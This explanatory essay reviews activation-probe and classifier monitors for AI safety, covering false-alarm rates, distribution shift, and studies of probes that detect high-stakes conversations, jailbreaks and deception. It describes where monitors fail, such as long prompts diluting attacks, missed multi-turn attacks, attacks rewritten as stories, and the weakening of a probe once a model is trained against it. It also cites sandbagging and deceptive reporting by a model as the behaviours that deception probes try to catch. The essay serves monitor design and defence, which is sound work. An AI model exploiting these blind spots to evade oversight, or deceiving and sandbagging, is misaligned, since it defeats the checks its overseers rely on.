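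When a probe only monitors a model, its inputs shift with what users ask and how the model behaves. If a developer also trains the model to lower the probe's score, the probe becomes part of the reward, and its accuracy on earlier data may no longer show how well it detects its target.

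## Building and testing monitors

Nearly all the traffic that a deployed monitor checks is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a monitor catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless requests, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and less than 1% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of its alarms are real.

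AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a high value can hide poor performance at the few thresholds a developer could use. The table converts AUROC into the share of attacks caught, assuming Gaussian scores with the same spread in both classes.

| AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 73% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 95% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.998 | 99.7% | 96% | 84% |

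### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o generated the training conversations, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them natural text. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best language model they tested caught 55%. The researchers conclude that most of these monitors shouldn't be used alone if a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe is still useful as a first filter, because it needs about a millionth of the compute of a similarly accurate language model.

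The more elaborate probes had only a small advantage. An attention probe was slightly better than a linear probe that averaged over all tokens, but the averaging probe was the strongest design when training data were scarce.

Labelled data from the deployment source helped more. Adding just 32 examples improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model. The synthetic training data remained useful even when 256 real examples were available. Some mistakes came from single words. For example, the attention probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

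### Which shifts broke the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues reported false alarms and misses separately for each shift in the data. They set every probe's threshold on validation data that differed from the test data, much as a developer must set one before seeing new traffic. Their overall error score weights a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed, very long prompts | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Overall error |
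|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

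Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the attack. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but longer harmless prompts then have more chances to trigger an alarm. If each token independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a misleadingly high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to.

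The first two monitors in the table show this trade-off clearly because they use the same training method and differ only in how they combine token scores. The moving-average version also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average.

Rolling attention computes a weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest window. Although trained only on short prompts, it nearly matched the attention probe trained on long ones. Changing the design was thus an alternative to training on long prompts for handling this shift, and it took far fewer resources. Neither fixed every failure. Rolling attention still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of that kind. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

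Every elaborate design in the table had a lower overall error than the linear probes, but those probes may have been weaker than necessary. On public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same code had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.944 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes.

One monitor combined a rolling-attention probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

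### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every exchange, and a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model checks the suspicious ones. Their final score is a nearly equal mix of the two monitors' scores. For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. According to Anthropic, the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

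Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The evidence that the new system needs less computation is much stronger, since it used about an eighth as much.

Recorded attacks allow a better comparison of probe designs. The researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training, and set each monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A linear probe that used all of the model's layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, close to the fine-tuned classifier's rate. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

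Two changes in training also helped. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so one stray high score doesn't trigger an alarm. The second gives more weight in the loss to the tokens that look most harmful. A harmful conversation often opens the same way as a harmless one, but its label covers the whole conversation. Without the weighting, training pushes the probe to rate the shared opening as half harmful.

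This probe's inputs and training method are elaborate, but its weights are still linear. It stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data. The study doesn't include a difference-in-means probe, so it can't show whether fitting the weights was necessary.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that caught almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a classifier retrained on more detailed rules reduced these diversions by about 85%. The announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful requests the narrower classifier lets through. To get a wider safety margin against cyberattacks, Anthropic accepted more false alarms with the later Fable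 5.1 than with Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was more capable.

### A frozen classifier under simulated drift

A model update changes the activations that a monitor reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this drift rather than testing a real update. They trained regularized logistic regression to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, which were last-token activations from two Qwen models, scaled to length 1. They then froze the classifier and altered the test comments' embeddings by adding random noise, adding a fixed vector, or rotating them.

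The classifier began with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. Drift below 0.01 on the researchers' scale lowered the AUROC by less than 5%, but drift above 0.02 lowered it almost to chance. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. A developer watching only average confidence could therefore miss the drop in AUROC.

A logistic regression classifier can be confident in a wrong answer because its confidence depends on how far the score is from zero. If noise changes a score from 2 to −2, the classifier switches to the wrong answer but its confidence stays at 88%.

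The collapse required more drift than Sahoo and colleagues report. They describe noise of 0.02 as about 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the 896 entries. The noise vector's length is therefore 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or about 60% of the embedding's length.

The result for the fixed vector is harder to explain. The paper reports that adding the same small vector to every embedding reduces AUROC to about chance. This doesn't follow from the paper's formula, because the added vector should move all the scores by nearly the same amount, which barely changes AUROC.

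Random noise also differs from an update because it destroys information, while an updated model may keep the same information along different directions, where a retrained probe could find it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not match real updates. Their experiment is a good reason to distrust confidence as a sign that a monitor still works, but it can't show how much a real update would damage the monitor.

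### Holding out whole domains

A monitor can score higher on a random test set by learning to recognize the sources of its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* measures this effect in probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and four language models. Ordinary cross-validation gave AUROCs 0.080 to 0.165 higher than a test that held out one whole dataset at a time. For individual datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points.

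The probes could easily have learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from, since a separate classifier did so with 96.6% accuracy. Between 28% and 44% of the malicious-prompt probes' most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

This is strong evidence for holding out whole datasets, the best supported of the design choices here. It doesn't show that a score on held-out datasets predicts performance in deployment, where the data may differ from all of them. David and colleagues also held out whole datasets when they compared probes, and found that the best design changed from one dataset to the next. A developer should therefore look at the worst held-out domains as well as the average.

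Such domains are also useful for choosing settings, such as which tokens to read. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that reading the last token worked much better than averaging over tokens for GPT-4o. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, however, reading the last token consistently worked poorly, so no fixed rule about which tokens to read fits both results.

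The same reasoning applies to regularization, because testing on a second source can reveal harm that cross-validation within one source misses. In the formality example, suppose the correlation between the two features is 0.9 in the training source and 0.5 in a held-out one. The best constant k for the held-out source is 0.8, because the probe then subtracts 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 times the helper feature, matching the correlation there. Changing k from 0 to 0.8 raises AUROC from 0.771 to 0.793 on the held-out source but lowers it from 0.948 to 0.884 on the training source. Which k is better depends on which source future traffic will resemble.

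There is little direct evidence for choosing regularization this way, so the advice rests mainly on reasoning. Ying and colleagues chose their truth probe by its average transfer and ended up with a weak penalty. Tillman and Mossing found that a strong penalty worked best for probes on ordinary activations, but they don't report choosing it on held-out domains. Neither study compared the two ways of choosing a penalty on a third, untouched domain.

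The third domain matters because a developer who tries many settings on the held-out domains can overfit to those too. Kramár and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the validation data. Of the hundred starting points, the one that did best in validation often did much worse on the test data than the one that did best there.

### Restricting a probe to components that transfer

Regularization shrinks a probe's weights according to variance, regardless of what each direction represents. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to choose directions by their meaning. They trained logistic regression probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading, with the model reporting to its manager in one and answering a direct question about the trade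 in the other. The third concerns sandbagging.

The researchers first found the principal components of the role-play activations, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each of the top 100 components, they gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values along that component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how well it would generalize beyond role-play. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating the model gave in two separate runs, and trained a new probe on only those. They used no data from the test domains.

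They also built an "oracle" to estimate how much improvement was possible, by adding whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. The oracle's probe weights still came from role-play data.

| Test dataset | All activations | 19 selected components | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

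On the remaining insider-trading dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left too little room to compare the methods.

The gain depended on which components were kept, not just how many. On both datasets in the table, the selected components clearly beat the 19 with the highest variance. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't improve on that probe. The useful directions were therefore present in the training data, but fitting to role-play labels gave too much weight to other directions.

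This is evidence that narrowing a fitted probe can improve transfer without labels from the new domain. But it comes from one model and one training dataset, and the sandbagging probe is still too weak to use. Yoo and Skapars also didn't test whether the selected components cause deceptive behaviour or compare their probe with a difference in means.

### A simple detector beside the fitted one

If two monitors make different mistakes, each can catch some of what the other misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone. They chose the weights of the average on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights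 did almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model to their probe improved on the probe alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, although no combination beat their strongest language model.

These pairs combine a monitor that reads activations with one that reads text. They support using different kinds of monitor together. The researchers didn't test a simple probe together with a fitted one on the same activations, or whether disagreement between monitors is a warning that the data have changed, so both ideas rest on reasoning alone.

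The formality example shows that such a warning must be interpreted carefully. On harmless responses from the training source, the difference-in-means and Fisher scores have a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation between the two features drops to zero, the Fisher probe becomes a much worse detector, but the correlation between the two probes' scores rises to 0.74. On the training source, the Fisher probe removes most of the noise that remains in the difference-in-means score. After the shift it no longer does, so the two scores share more noise.

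A developer should therefore record how often the detectors normally agree and investigate if that rate rises or falls. This check needs no labels, because nearly all traffic is harmless. But it can't show which detector has failed, and if harmless traffic stays the same, it can miss a new kind of attack that both detectors overlook.

### Rechecking thresholds

A change in the spread of scores can make a threshold useless before anyone notices that the monitor is catching fewer harmful responses. In the formality example, suppose a developer sets the Fisher probe and the difference-in-means probe to each flag 1% of harmless responses. If the features' correlation vanishes, the Fisher probe flags 23% of them at the same threshold, while the difference-in-means probe still flags 1%.

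Real systems show smaller differences. Anthropic had set both its older system and its first exchange classifier, which reads requests and replies together, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, the older system flagged 0.073% and the exchange classifier flagged 0.038%, so WildChat was only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate in use. Testing on such a collection can also miss high false-alarm rates for particular kinds of requests. For example, the probe in the newer system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

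After each model update, a developer can run the new model on recent traffic and reset the threshold to the allowed false-alarm rate. To check how many attacks the monitor still catches, the developer also needs labelled attacks with activations from the updated model. None of these studies followed a deployed monitor through a real update, so the case for repeating these steps after every update is based on the artificial drift experiment and reasoning. Training a system against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative.

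### Choosing between two monitors

In this invented example, a fitted monitor and a simple one both give harmless requests an average score of 0 on familiar data. Harmful requests average 3.6 on the fitted monitor and 2.9 on the simple one. The standard deviation is 1 for both monitors and both kinds of request. After the data shifts, the averages for harmful requests fall to 2.2 on the fitted monitor and 2.6 on the simple one, and the standard deviation of the fitted monitor's scores rises to 1.4 for both kinds of request.

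The developer sets both thresholds to give 1% false alarms on familiar data. The fitted monitor then catches 89.9% of attacks and the simple one 71.7%. After the shift, at the same thresholds, they catch 46.4% and 60.8%. The fitted monitor's lead of 18.2 points has become a deficit of 14.4. If p is the probability of the shift, the simple monitor catches more on average when

14.4 × p > 18.2 × (1 − p)

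which means when p is above 56%.

This comparison is too kind to the fitted monitor, whose false-alarm rate has risen to 4.8% while the simple monitor's is still 1%. If the developer can afford only 1%, the fitted monitor needs a higher threshold after the shift, and its catch rate falls to 22.5%. The simple monitor is then the better choice whenever the shift is more than 32% likely. The answer also depends on the size of the budget:

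| False-alarm budget | Fitted, familiar | Simple, familiar | Fitted, shifted | Simple, shifted | Simple catches more if shift is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 13% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 71.7% | 22.5% | 60.8% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 69.5% | 42.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% | 52% |

When many false alarms are allowed, both monitors catch nearly everything on familiar data, so the fitted one has little advantage to offset its losses after the shift. Its advantage on familiar data is much larger when few false alarms are allowed. Other numbers could give a different pattern, so a developer should compare the monitors at the false-alarm rate the service will use.

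The developer could also run both monitors, each with a false-alarm budget of 0.5%, and flag a request if either one raises an alarm. Total false alarms then stay at or below 1%. The pair catches everything its better member does, so it catches at least 84.7% of attacks on familiar data and at least 51.0% after the shift. On average, even these minimum rates beat either monitor alone if the probability of the shift is between about 15% and 57%. A developer who can't estimate that probability closely therefore has a reason to keep the simple monitor running, even when the fitted one scores higher on every familiar test.
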